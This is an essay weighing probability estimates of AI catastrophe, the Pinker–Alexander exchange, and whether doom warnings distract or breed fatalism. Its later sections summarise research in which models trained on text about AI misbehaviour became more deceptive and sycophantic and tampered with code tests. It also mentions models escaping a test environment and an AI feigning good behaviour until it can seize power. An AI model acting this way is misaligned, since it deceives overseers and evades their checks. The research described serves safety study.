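The Irish Times soon attributed the number to a "whistleblower" and moved the deadline to 2030. The journalist Amanda Shendruk also moved the deadline to 2030 in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), a critique of such numbers. At a constant rate, a 10% risk over ten years comes to only about 4% by the end of 2030. Narayanan and Kapoor had described something like this in 2024, when they wrote that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

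Shendruk, who cites their essay, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that its authority comes entirely from the reputation of whoever states it. Jake Gold, an engineer who works on AI infrastructure, made a similar complaint in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026). He noted that Hubinger finished college in 2019 and that no field has a record of predicting extinctions. Gold thinks AI poses serious risks and wants people in the industry to explain them without inventing a probability. A reader who adopted 10% because of Hubinger's job title should therefore move back toward her previous estimate.

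Gold is right about how the public hears such numbers. In *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* (2026), Dean Valentine compares statements like Hubinger's to a financial adviser telling a client that her portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust, and later admitting to a guess. The client would be angry even if the adviser had sincerely believed the figure. Valentine's remedies all have drawbacks. A speaker can explain that no good model exists before giving a number, but people will quote the number alone. She can instead speak of "a small but serious chance", but one listener may take that to mean 0.5% and another 20%.

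Harford asked what estimates of p(doom) are for. He describes a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Their figures might have been perfectly accurate, but they hadn't asked whether that power would be in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Harford wants serious discussion of how to regulate AI and how to stop it from killing everyone, and he doubts that exchanging estimates is a good way to start. The comparison is good, because a government that knew p(doom) exactly would still not know what was likely to go wrong or how to prevent it. But it would know how much effort the problem deserved, and Harford's planners needed to know that too.

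### The probability behind doing nothing

Molly Hickman, who worked for Metaculus, replied to the original essay in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), arguing that Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts of their own. They write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, and she asks by how much. Commenters on the original essay were puzzled that Narayanan and Kapoor could be so sure how a policy would affect a danger that nobody can estimate.

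Narayanan and Kapoor have a partial defence. A person can know that worn brakes make a crash more likely without knowing how likely a crash is. She knows this because she understands how brakes work and what happens when they fail. Anyone who says that restrictions would make an AI catastrophe more likely needs a comparable understanding of AI, companies and governments. In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor deny that forecasters have it, and they leave the argument about restrictions for later. Ruth's claim that racing ahead increases the danger needs the same kind of support.

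Doing nothing can also imply a probability. Suppose a safety rule costs $10 billion and would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by a tenth, and a government values avoiding the catastrophe at $1,000 trillion. On a simple expected-value calculation, the rule is worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.01%, because 0.0001 × 0.1 × $1,000 trillion is $10 billion. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive acts as if the probability were lower, even if no official has named a figure. But if it rejects the rule because it doubts the rule would work, or because of the principle of legitimacy, its decision implies no probability.

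Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such calculations because some people give extinction an almost infinite cost, which leads back to Pascal's mugging. The example avoids this by using a finite cost. It also doesn't require an exact p(doom), since the government only needs to know whether the probability is above or below 0.01%. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* uses a threshold in the same way. It treats even a 1% chance that, within a decade, people will develop a technology humanity might not survive as enough to justify urgent research and precautions.

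Hickman also defends probabilities that nobody can check against the outcome. She thinks words are worse, because people understand phrases such as "almost certainly not" very differently. Nuclear escalation also has no good reference class, but governments have to plan for it. Her best example of a useful forecast is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In December 2021, Metaculus users put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34%. Their estimate jumped to 70% on February 11, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying that Russia would not invade. The invasion began on February 24. This shows that numbers can help with a one-off event, though the answer in this case came within weeks.

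Even when a probability can't be tested, people can check whether it is consistent with the speaker's other probabilities. Hickman imagines two people who would both worry more about AI catastrophe if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The first puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million and the chance of such an attack at 1%, and would raise his estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of the attack times a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe after it is already one in 100,000, ten times his stated figure. The second puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and the chance of the attack at 80%, and would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 10.2% if the attack happened. Her numbers are consistent if she would lower that estimate to 9.2% without an attack, because 0.8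 × 10.2 + 0.2 × 9.2 = 10.

Hickman seems not to have noticed the sceptic's mistake, which nobody could have found if the sceptic had said only that the danger was negligible. But consistency is a weak test, and someone with consistent numbers can be as far from the truth as anyone else. Ruth can use her credences to plan and to discover what would change her mind, but she has nothing that obliges a government to adopt them, so this reply doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim.

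### Policies that suit any estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". They also want governments to change how they make policy so that they respond better to new evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the spending they favour in *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026), their follow-up to the republished essay. They think AI makes existing dangers such as pandemics and cyberattacks worse, and that governments spend far too little on preparing for them. In 2019 a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy. It put the cost of adequate preparation at $1 to $2 per person a year in most countries. World output is roughly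 $13,000 a head, so a 5% loss is about $650. Spending $2 a year therefore pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of such a pandemic by a third of a percentage point, even without counting the lives saved. This argument holds at any p(doom), and it becomes stronger if AI makes it easier to engineer a virus. Yet governments have provided only a fraction of the money, even since Covid, which shows that a policy can go unfunded when nobody has a good reason to reject it.

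A costly policy is a harder test. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the Los Angeles Times, it would ban developing superintelligent AI until a federal regulator sets safety rules, and would urge the United States to seek international agreements to do the same. Coxon had also written that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI models, which he called costly, in a passage quoted in Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*.

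Suppose that a ban forgoes benefits worth 0.1% of what a catastrophe would destroy, and that it removes a tenth of the danger. The effects, as shares of what a catastrophe would destroy, are:

| Probability of catastrophe | Expected loss avoided | Cost of the ban | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.1% | −0.1% |
| 0.38% | 0.038% | 0.1% | −0.062% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 3% | 0.3% | 0.1% | +0.2% |
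| 10% | 1% | 0.1% | +0.9% |

The ban fails Narayanan and Kapoor's test because it does no good if the danger is negligible. Every other costly policy whose only purpose is to prevent an AI catastrophe also fails, however likely the catastrophe is. Under their test, the decision therefore depends on the lowest estimate in the range. In a comment on the essay, one reader asked whether policies shouldn't also be helpful if the risk is high. Having no ban fails that version, because it gives up a net benefit of 0.9% if the risk is 10%.

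Someone who refuses to choose a probability could compare the worst mistake on each side. If estimates range from 0% to 10%, a government that wrongly imposes the ban loses 0.1%, and one that wrongly refuses it loses up to 0.9%, so the ban looks better. If they range from 0% to 1.5%, a wrong refusal loses at most 0.05%, so the ban looks worse. The ban looks better only if the top of the range is above 2%. Hickman also asked Narayanan and Kapoor what range of estimates they had in mind, and the result here depends on that range. To exclude 10%, they would have to argue that it is too high, which is the argument about credence that they set out to avoid.

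They could reject the ban at every estimate of p(doom) by showing that it would increase the danger. If it drove the work to less careful companies or countries, for instance, the second column would be negative and every row would count against the ban. Their case would then depend on what a ban does, and the unreliability of p(doom) would add nothing to it.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to respond better to new evidence, which suggests a compromise. A government could prepare the inspectors, legal powers and international agreements now and impose a ban only if AI systems gave clearer signs of danger. Preparation would cost much less than a ban, and some of it would be useful in any case. But it would be enough only if those signs came early. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late, and Carlsmith thinks a misaligned system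 might behave well until it could seize power.

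## Steven Pinker and the harms of predicting doom

Narayanan and Kapoor asked what a government may do with a prediction of catastrophe, but Piotr told Ruth that she shouldn't be making the prediction at all, because it frightens people and distracts them from harms that AI already causes. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who writes about human progress, has defended a similar view since 2018. He also argues, separately, that AI is less dangerous than Ruth thinks, and only those arguments could show that she is wrong.

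### *Enlightenment Now*

In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker argued that spreading fear of hypothetical disasters can endanger humanity. False alarms can cause real disasters, as when American fears of a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union helped to set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s. People also have only so much money, talent and capacity for worry, and exotic dangers compete for these with climate change and nuclear war. Finally, Pinker thought that constant talk of doom makes people fatalistic, because those who believe humanity is finished anyway have no reason to give up fossil fuels or press governments about nuclear weapons.

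Pinker's evidence for fatalism was a 2013 survey in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. He reported that most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the future looks grim, "so we have to focus on looking after ourselves and those we love".

Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley, who ran the survey, also found that nearly 80% of all respondents agreed that we need to transform our worldview and way of life to create a better future. About half agreed with the statement Pinker quoted. These shares add up to about 130%, so at least about 30% of respondents must have agreed with both, which means that wanting to look after one's family doesn't rule out wanting change. The majority Pinker reported among the pessimists may also be little higher than the half among all respondents. The survey questioned people only once, so it can't show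 whether warnings made anyone give up or whether gloomy people simply agree with gloomy statements.

Phil Torres, a philosopher who writes about existential risk, published a long critique of this part of the book in 2018. Torres traced Pinker's quotations to their sources and complained that Pinker had taken several out of context. Torres's complaint is a reason to check Pinker's evidence, as with the survey, but it doesn't show that predicting doom is harmless.

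In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker also wrote that one can always imagine a malevolent, all-powerful and tamperproof computer, and that the way to deal with it is "straightforward: don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues treat this as an example of what they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, which holds that people will have several chances to stop a dangerous AI before it can destroy them. They point out that people who worry about AI rely on the same idea. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which called for a six-month pause in AI development, was an attempt to use one of those chances. Pinker's advice works only if the people who might build such a machine believe it would be dangerous, and warnings are one way for them to find out.

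### The open letters of 2026

On September 20, 2026, Scott Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate about AI. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool" because they reduce a complicated question to two sides and reward clever put-downs. He apologised for any offence he had given but still called most doom scenarios preposterous. His example was the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and uses human bodies as raw material.

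Alexander had accused Pinker of claiming, or sharing others' claims, that people fear AI because they are male, or that nobody should trust them because they live unconventional lives. Pinker denied that this was his main contribution and set out his arguments about AI instead. If Alexander's description is fair, those remarks were crude modesty arguments, since a person's sex and living arrangements are irrelevant to whether engineers can control a superintelligence.

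According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on the letter, Pinker also admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and hadn't expected AI companies to release products so recklessly. He found it ironic that many of the people driving the race came from the community that had warned about it. The dangers he takes seriously are bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper constraints. He thinks doom scenarios don't help with these, but careful safety engineering, independent oversight, accountability and human control would.

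The first concession weakens any case for safety that depends on AI remaining limited. The second weakens his earlier argument, "don't build one", which depends on companies holding back when they should. Pinker also denies that capable AI systems would want power over people, and neither concession shows that they would.

Alexander answered with an open letter of his own. Pinker had argued that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow until it becomes omniscience, whereas any real intelligent system is a mechanism good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, whatever the word means exactly, and that later models will probably improve in the same way. He recalled that in a 2022 debate about models that couldn't add one trophy to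 two, Pinker had guessed that making the models larger wouldn't fix such failures, but GPT-4 could do the sum. By the time Alexander wrote, an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

He also cited research in which a single factor explained about 80% of the differences between AI models' scores on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering. To show that a word can be vague and still useful, he described a 2017 joke paper about size. It argued that machines could never be larger than humans because some things are tall and thin while others are short and fat, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

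This is a good reply to the claim that "more intelligent than humans" means nothing. It is weaker against Pinker's point about observation and experiment, because the need for them could slow down a very intelligent system even if the idea of one is coherent. Alexander grants that progress will level off eventually, but says that nobody has a convincing reason to think this will happen just below human ability. He too is relying on what nobody knows, but he can also point to the trend of the past several years.

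In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, Hanania had suggested a different explanation to Pinker by email: rejecting poor objections to IQ research had led people to think of intelligence as one scale running across animals, humans and machines. If so, their belief has a doubtful origin, but that doesn't make it false, and Alexander's evidence about AI test scores doesn't depend on where the idea came from.

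In November, Pinker wrote a much longer reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). It begins with the "AI 2027" scenario, which Alexander co-wrote and in which a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three, higher than the chance prediction markets gave Marco Rubio of winning the next Republican presidential nomination. The comparison makes the figure vivid, but it isn't a reason to think the figure is too high.

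Pinker also remarks that 2027, which the forecasters had called their most likely year, was only six weeks away. In the scenario, the killing happens in mid-2030, so people's survival into 2028 wouldn't refute it. If 2027 passed without any great advance in AI, that would be much stronger evidence against it.

Judging by *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a parody that awards points to both men, Pinker called Alexander's odds "moods with decimal points" in his reply and argued that AI's dependence on humans for chips and electricity protects us. Robbins says the two men agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it. Alexander wants more than Pinker does, including limits on computing power and an international agreement to slow AI down.

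Pinker's claims have different effects on the probability of catastrophe if they are true:

| Pinker's claim | What it is about | Effect on the probability, if true |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence is not one quantity that can grow without limit | AI | Lowers it |
| Intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate | AI | Lowers it |
| AI depends on human-made chips and electricity | AI | Lowers it |
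| Alexander's odds are "moods with decimal points" | The estimate | Moves it toward the fallback estimate |
| Doom scenarios don't help against bioterrorism or cyberattacks | Effects of talking | None directly |
| Constant talk of doom makes people fatalistic | Effects of talking | Raises it, if fatalists take fewer precautions |
| People who warned about AI now drive the race | Effects of talking | Raises it, if the warnings sped up the race |

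The three claims about AI are proper replies to Ruth, though each can be disputed. For instance, Swoboda and colleagues doubt that dependence on humans would restrain a superintelligence for long, since it could earn money on financial markets and persuade people to supply what it needs. The claims about the effects of predicting doom give no reason to think catastrophe is less likely.

### Reasons to believe and reasons to speak

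Suppose a billionaire offers Ruth a million dollars if she sincerely comes to believe that AI is safe. The offer gives her an excellent reason to want that belief, and perhaps to read whatever might produce it, but no new evidence that AI is safe. Philosophers call this the wrong kind of reason for a belief. Piotr's argument has the same fault, since he cites only the bad effects of believing in a catastrophe.

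The effects do matter to what Ruth should say. Let p be her credence in the catastrophe and L the loss it would cause. Suppose that a public warning would remove a fraction k of the danger and do harm H through fear, distraction and wasted effort. On a simple expected-value calculation, she should issue the warning if

pkL > H.

If the warning would remove a hundredth of the danger, and its harm equals 0.05% of the loss from a catastrophe, the threshold for speaking is 5%. Ruth should speak up if her credence is 10% and keep quiet if it is 1%. Her credence affects whether she should speak, but whether she should speak doesn't affect her credence. Someone who wants to use Piotr's harms to silence her has to first settle how likely an AI catastrophe is, or show that the harms outweigh the benefit even at her own estimate.

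A stronger claim would avoid the question. The subtitle of Pinker's September letter says that "doomerism may be counterproductive". If warnings increase the danger, k is negative, and Ruth shouldn't issue them whatever her credence. But a person who believes that doom talk will make an AI catastrophe more likely can't also use that belief as a reason to think the catastrophe impossible, because a warning can increase a danger only if there is some danger already.

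Ruth can also be careful without staying silent. She can say which outcome she means and by when, give her reasons along with the number, and mention what would reduce the danger. A doctor with bad news also has to choose how and when to say it.

People can also cause harm by taking a warning too far. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about existential risk from AI and posted in the chat group of PauseAI, a campaign to halt the development of more powerful AI. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. One attack doesn't establish how often warnings lead to violence, but anyone who tells the public that everyone will die has a good reason to rule out violence explicitly, even if the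 warning is right.

### Predictions that change the outcome

A prediction's effects have no bearing on its truth unless it changes what people do in a way that affects whether it comes true. The best-known case is the self-fulfilling prophecy, which the sociologist Robert Merton named in 1948. Belief in such a prophecy makes it true, as when depositors hear that a sound bank is about to fail and withdraw their money, causing it to fail. A self-defeating prediction leads people to prevent what it predicts, as when a flood forecast persuades a town to build a wall that keeps it dry.

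Most warnings are meant to prevent what they predict. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. They had just heard that two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment. If governments act on the letter and nothing terrible happens, the signatories will have got what they wanted, although some people will say their fears were unfounded.

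Such cases call for a distinction between two probabilities. Ruth may think there is a 70% chance of catastrophe if nobody acts on the warnings and a 10% chance if people do. If she thinks it equally likely that they will act or not, her credence is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4. If someone reminds her that people usually respond to alarms, she has good reason to lower her credence, because this is evidence that people will act. But it is also a reason to issue the alarm, so it doesn't help Piotr.

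A forecaster whom everybody believes has a harder task, because her announcement changes the thing she is forecasting. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a correct public forecast can still exist. Let f(p) be the true probability of catastrophe once she has announced p and people have reacted. She needs a number for which

p = f(p).

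Suppose alarm makes people careful, so f(p) = 0.5 − 0.4p. The danger is 50% if everyone thinks they are safe and 10% if everyone is certain of doom. If the forecaster announces 50%, people take more care and the danger falls to 30%. If she then corrects herself to 30%, people relax and it rises to 38%. The only figure that remains correct after she announces it is 0.5/1.4, or about 36%.

Now suppose instead that Pinker is right about fatalism and alarm makes people give up, so that f(p) = 0.1 + 0.6p. The danger is 10% if nobody expects a catastrophe, and the correct public forecast is 0.1/0.4, or 25%, so fatalism has raised the danger by 15 percentage points. If doom talk makes people act, it is useful because it reduces the danger, and if it makes them give up, it is harmful because it increases the danger. Piotr needs the talk to be harmful and also to reduce the danger, which could happen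 only in a roundabout way, for example if panic wrecked the economy and stopped AI research with it.

One version of the argument does give a reason to prefer the lower forecast. Suppose governments keep working on safety as long as the public puts the danger below 30%, and stop if the public puts it higher. The danger is 5% if they keep working and 60% if they stop. Then 5% and 60% are both correct public forecasts, since each becomes true if people believe it. The evidence about AI can't show which to announce, and a forecaster who could make everyone believe either one should announce 5%. This is the strongest argument for Piotr's side, but it requires that the public's mood be the main cause of the danger and that one speaker can control that mood. Ruth can't control the public's mood, and she doubts that an optimistic public would solve the technical problem of making AI systems safe.

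The opposite pattern may also exist. If warnings about superintelligence convinced ambitious people that they had to build it first, the warnings would have added to the danger. Pinker's remark about who is driving the race suggests something like this. Alexander (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the heads of AI companies who warn about AI were giving the same warnings before they had companies, and often before the industry existed, so they can't have invented the danger to sell products. Both points can be correct, since a sincere warning can have terrible results, but neither is evidence of how dangerous AI is.

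### Stories about AI in training data

Predictions might also affect the AI systems themselves. Developers train language models on text that includes novels about murderous robots and essays that explain how an AI would deceive its makers. A model might learn from such text that AI systems deceive people. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, described this worry in a 2025 essay, *Self-Fulfilling Misalignment Data Might Be Poisoning Our AI Models*.

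Experiments support the basic mechanism. In *Taken out of context* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on descriptions of made-up chatbots, one of which always answers in German, without showing the models any examples of its answers. When the researchers later asked a model to reply as that chatbot, it sometimes answered in German.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained some models on artificial documents claiming that the company's model Claude often engages in reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how people score its work. They trained others on documents claiming that Claude never does this. Neither set of documents contained demonstrations of reward hacking. The models trained on the first set flattered users more and reasoned more deceptively, and some tampered with the tests meant to check their code. Further training of the kind companies use before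 release removed the worst behaviour, but some milder effects remained.

*Alignment Pretraining*, a 2026 paper by Cameron Tice and colleagues, tested this more directly. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and varied how much of the training text discussed AI systems behaving badly or well. Extra text about misbehaving AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often in test scenarios. Extra text about well-behaved AI reduced the rate from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

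These models are small by current standards, and choosing an answer in a test scenario is very different from seizing power. Still, the results make it plausible that writing about dangerous AI makes AI slightly more dangerous, which is a real drawback of Ruth's prediction. It is also, if anything, a reason to think the danger is greater. She doesn't have to keep quiet to avoid this effect, because developers choose their training data. They can filter out some of the alarming text while people continue to read it, or add text about AI systems that behave well, which had a large effect in this experiment.

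### Whether warnings distract

Piotr's first premise, that doom talk does harm, needs evidence like any other claim about the world. *Nature* made the claim about distraction in a 2023 editorial, which *Big Bang, Low Bar* quotes as saying that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of Britain's House of Lords has said that apocalyptic concerns are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. Whether the concerns distract policymakers is a separate question from whether they are exaggerated, because it depends on how policymakers respond rather than on AI.

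Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such narratives affect the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons. Except for a control group, which read nothing, each participant read five headlines with short introductions, all about either existential risks from AI, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

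The existential-risk headlines did make people more worried about existential risk. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If worry were a fixed budget, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. These were the changes, compared with the control group:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change | Adjusted p-value |
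|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, 1 to 5 | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if the headlines had no effect. The researchers adjusted theirs because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing them all at the usual 5% level would produce about three or four false positives if every true effect were zero. Six of the seven changes are increases, but only the first is clearly different from zero.

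The single fall is the best evidence for distraction. After reading about extinction, people may have thought that biased software mattered less by comparison. But the fall just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and didn't reappear in the third experiment, which was larger. Based on the unadjusted p-value there, 0.45, the true change was probably between about −0.2 and +0.4 points on a ten-point scale, so a large drop is unlikely but a small one is possible.

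The experiments measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines. Years of such headlines could have a different effect, and so could headlines that reach a minister or research funder, who has limited money and time to allocate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see human qualities in AI, cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible. The review concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

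Swoboda and colleagues reasoned that if existential risk were distracting lawmakers, they would neglect present harms. But California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risk, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Google searches about AI ethics had held steady or grown, and organisations working on it had kept their funding. Swoboda and colleagues also argued that executives' influence on policy comes from their money and power, since tobacco and energy executives had plenty of influence while playing down the risks of their products.

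They accepted that some trade-offs are real. The effort developers spend cleaning training data to reduce bias, for example, may do nothing about a model that seeks power. Their evidence also consists of a few examples, mostly from America, and nobody can observe how much attention present harms would have received if existential risk had never come up. The evidence makes a large distraction unlikely but doesn't rule out a smaller one.

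Polls from autumn 2026 also support this. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes figures from the pollster David Shor in which 80% of American voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would cause widespread job losses within five to ten years. Fewer expected a threat to humanity's survival, even though warnings of extinction were very common at the time, in the weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation.

Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* makes a subtler complaint, "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing". It argues that the news treats people in the AI industry as the only real experts, so critics such as the linguist Emily Bender get little attention whether the insiders promise paradise or predict doom. This may well be true, and journalists could fix it by interviewing a wider range of people, some of whom would also be worried.

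### Whether warnings make people give up

Pinker's fatalist has usually come to believe that nothing will help, which is different from expecting the worst. In the formula for speaking, fatalism is the belief that k is zero. A person who thinks doom is 90% likely but preventable has a strong reason to act, while one who thinks it is 10% likely but unavoidable has none. Warnings should therefore cause less despair when they include something useful to do.

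Research on health campaigns supports this. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples, totaling more than 27,000 people, to study messages meant to frighten people into actions such as quitting smoking or getting vaccinated. The messages worked moderately well on average, and better when they told people they could do something about the danger. The researchers found no conditions under which the messages reliably backfired. Warnings about superintelligence might work less well, because an ordinary citizen, unlike a smoker, can do very little about the danger.

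The public didn't seem resigned in 2026. One national poll that Mowshowitz cites found that nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. Shor found that the importance voters attach to AI had grown as much in one week as in the previous year, and that large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action, even when the pollsters mentioned the risk from China. Nate Soares, who used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, went to Washington to meet one representative, and at least six came through the room to ask how much time they had and what to do. At least one congressman, Greg Casar, had become worried after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

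Polls and a meeting can't show how many people quietly gave up, and public anger may fade without producing any laws. But if alarming forecasts made people fatalistic, those who heard them would want less done about the danger, and these people wanted more. On present evidence, Piotr's warning about despair applies to some individuals but not to the public as a whole.

### The costs of false reassurance

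In early 2009, hundreds of small tremors shook the Italian city of L'Aquila. Bernardo De Bernardinis, an official of the civil protection agency, told a television reporter that there was no danger, and agreed that people could relax with a glass of wine. Six days later, an earthquake killed more than 300 people. Some survivors said their relatives would normally have slept outdoors after a strong tremor, but stayed inside because of such reassurances. A court convicted De Bernardinis of manslaughter.

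Under Piotr's rule, claims that do harm are less likely to be true. The harm done by this reassurance would then be evidence that an earthquake was coming, which it was not. Most series of small tremors end without a large earthquake, so the official was probably right that one was unlikely, but wrong to say that there was no danger. The rule also contradicts itself when believing in a catastrophe and believing it won't happen both do harm, because it would then make both outcomes less likely.

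Reassurance about AI can do similar harm. Someone who had planned around Pinker's early doubts about language models would have been badly prepared for the systems of 2026, just as someone who sold everything after reading an alarming scenario may regret it. People who are sure that nothing can go wrong have as little reason to take precautions as people who are sure that everyone will die. Pinker wants independent oversight and careful engineering, which governments are unlikely to fund if voters hear only his reassurances.
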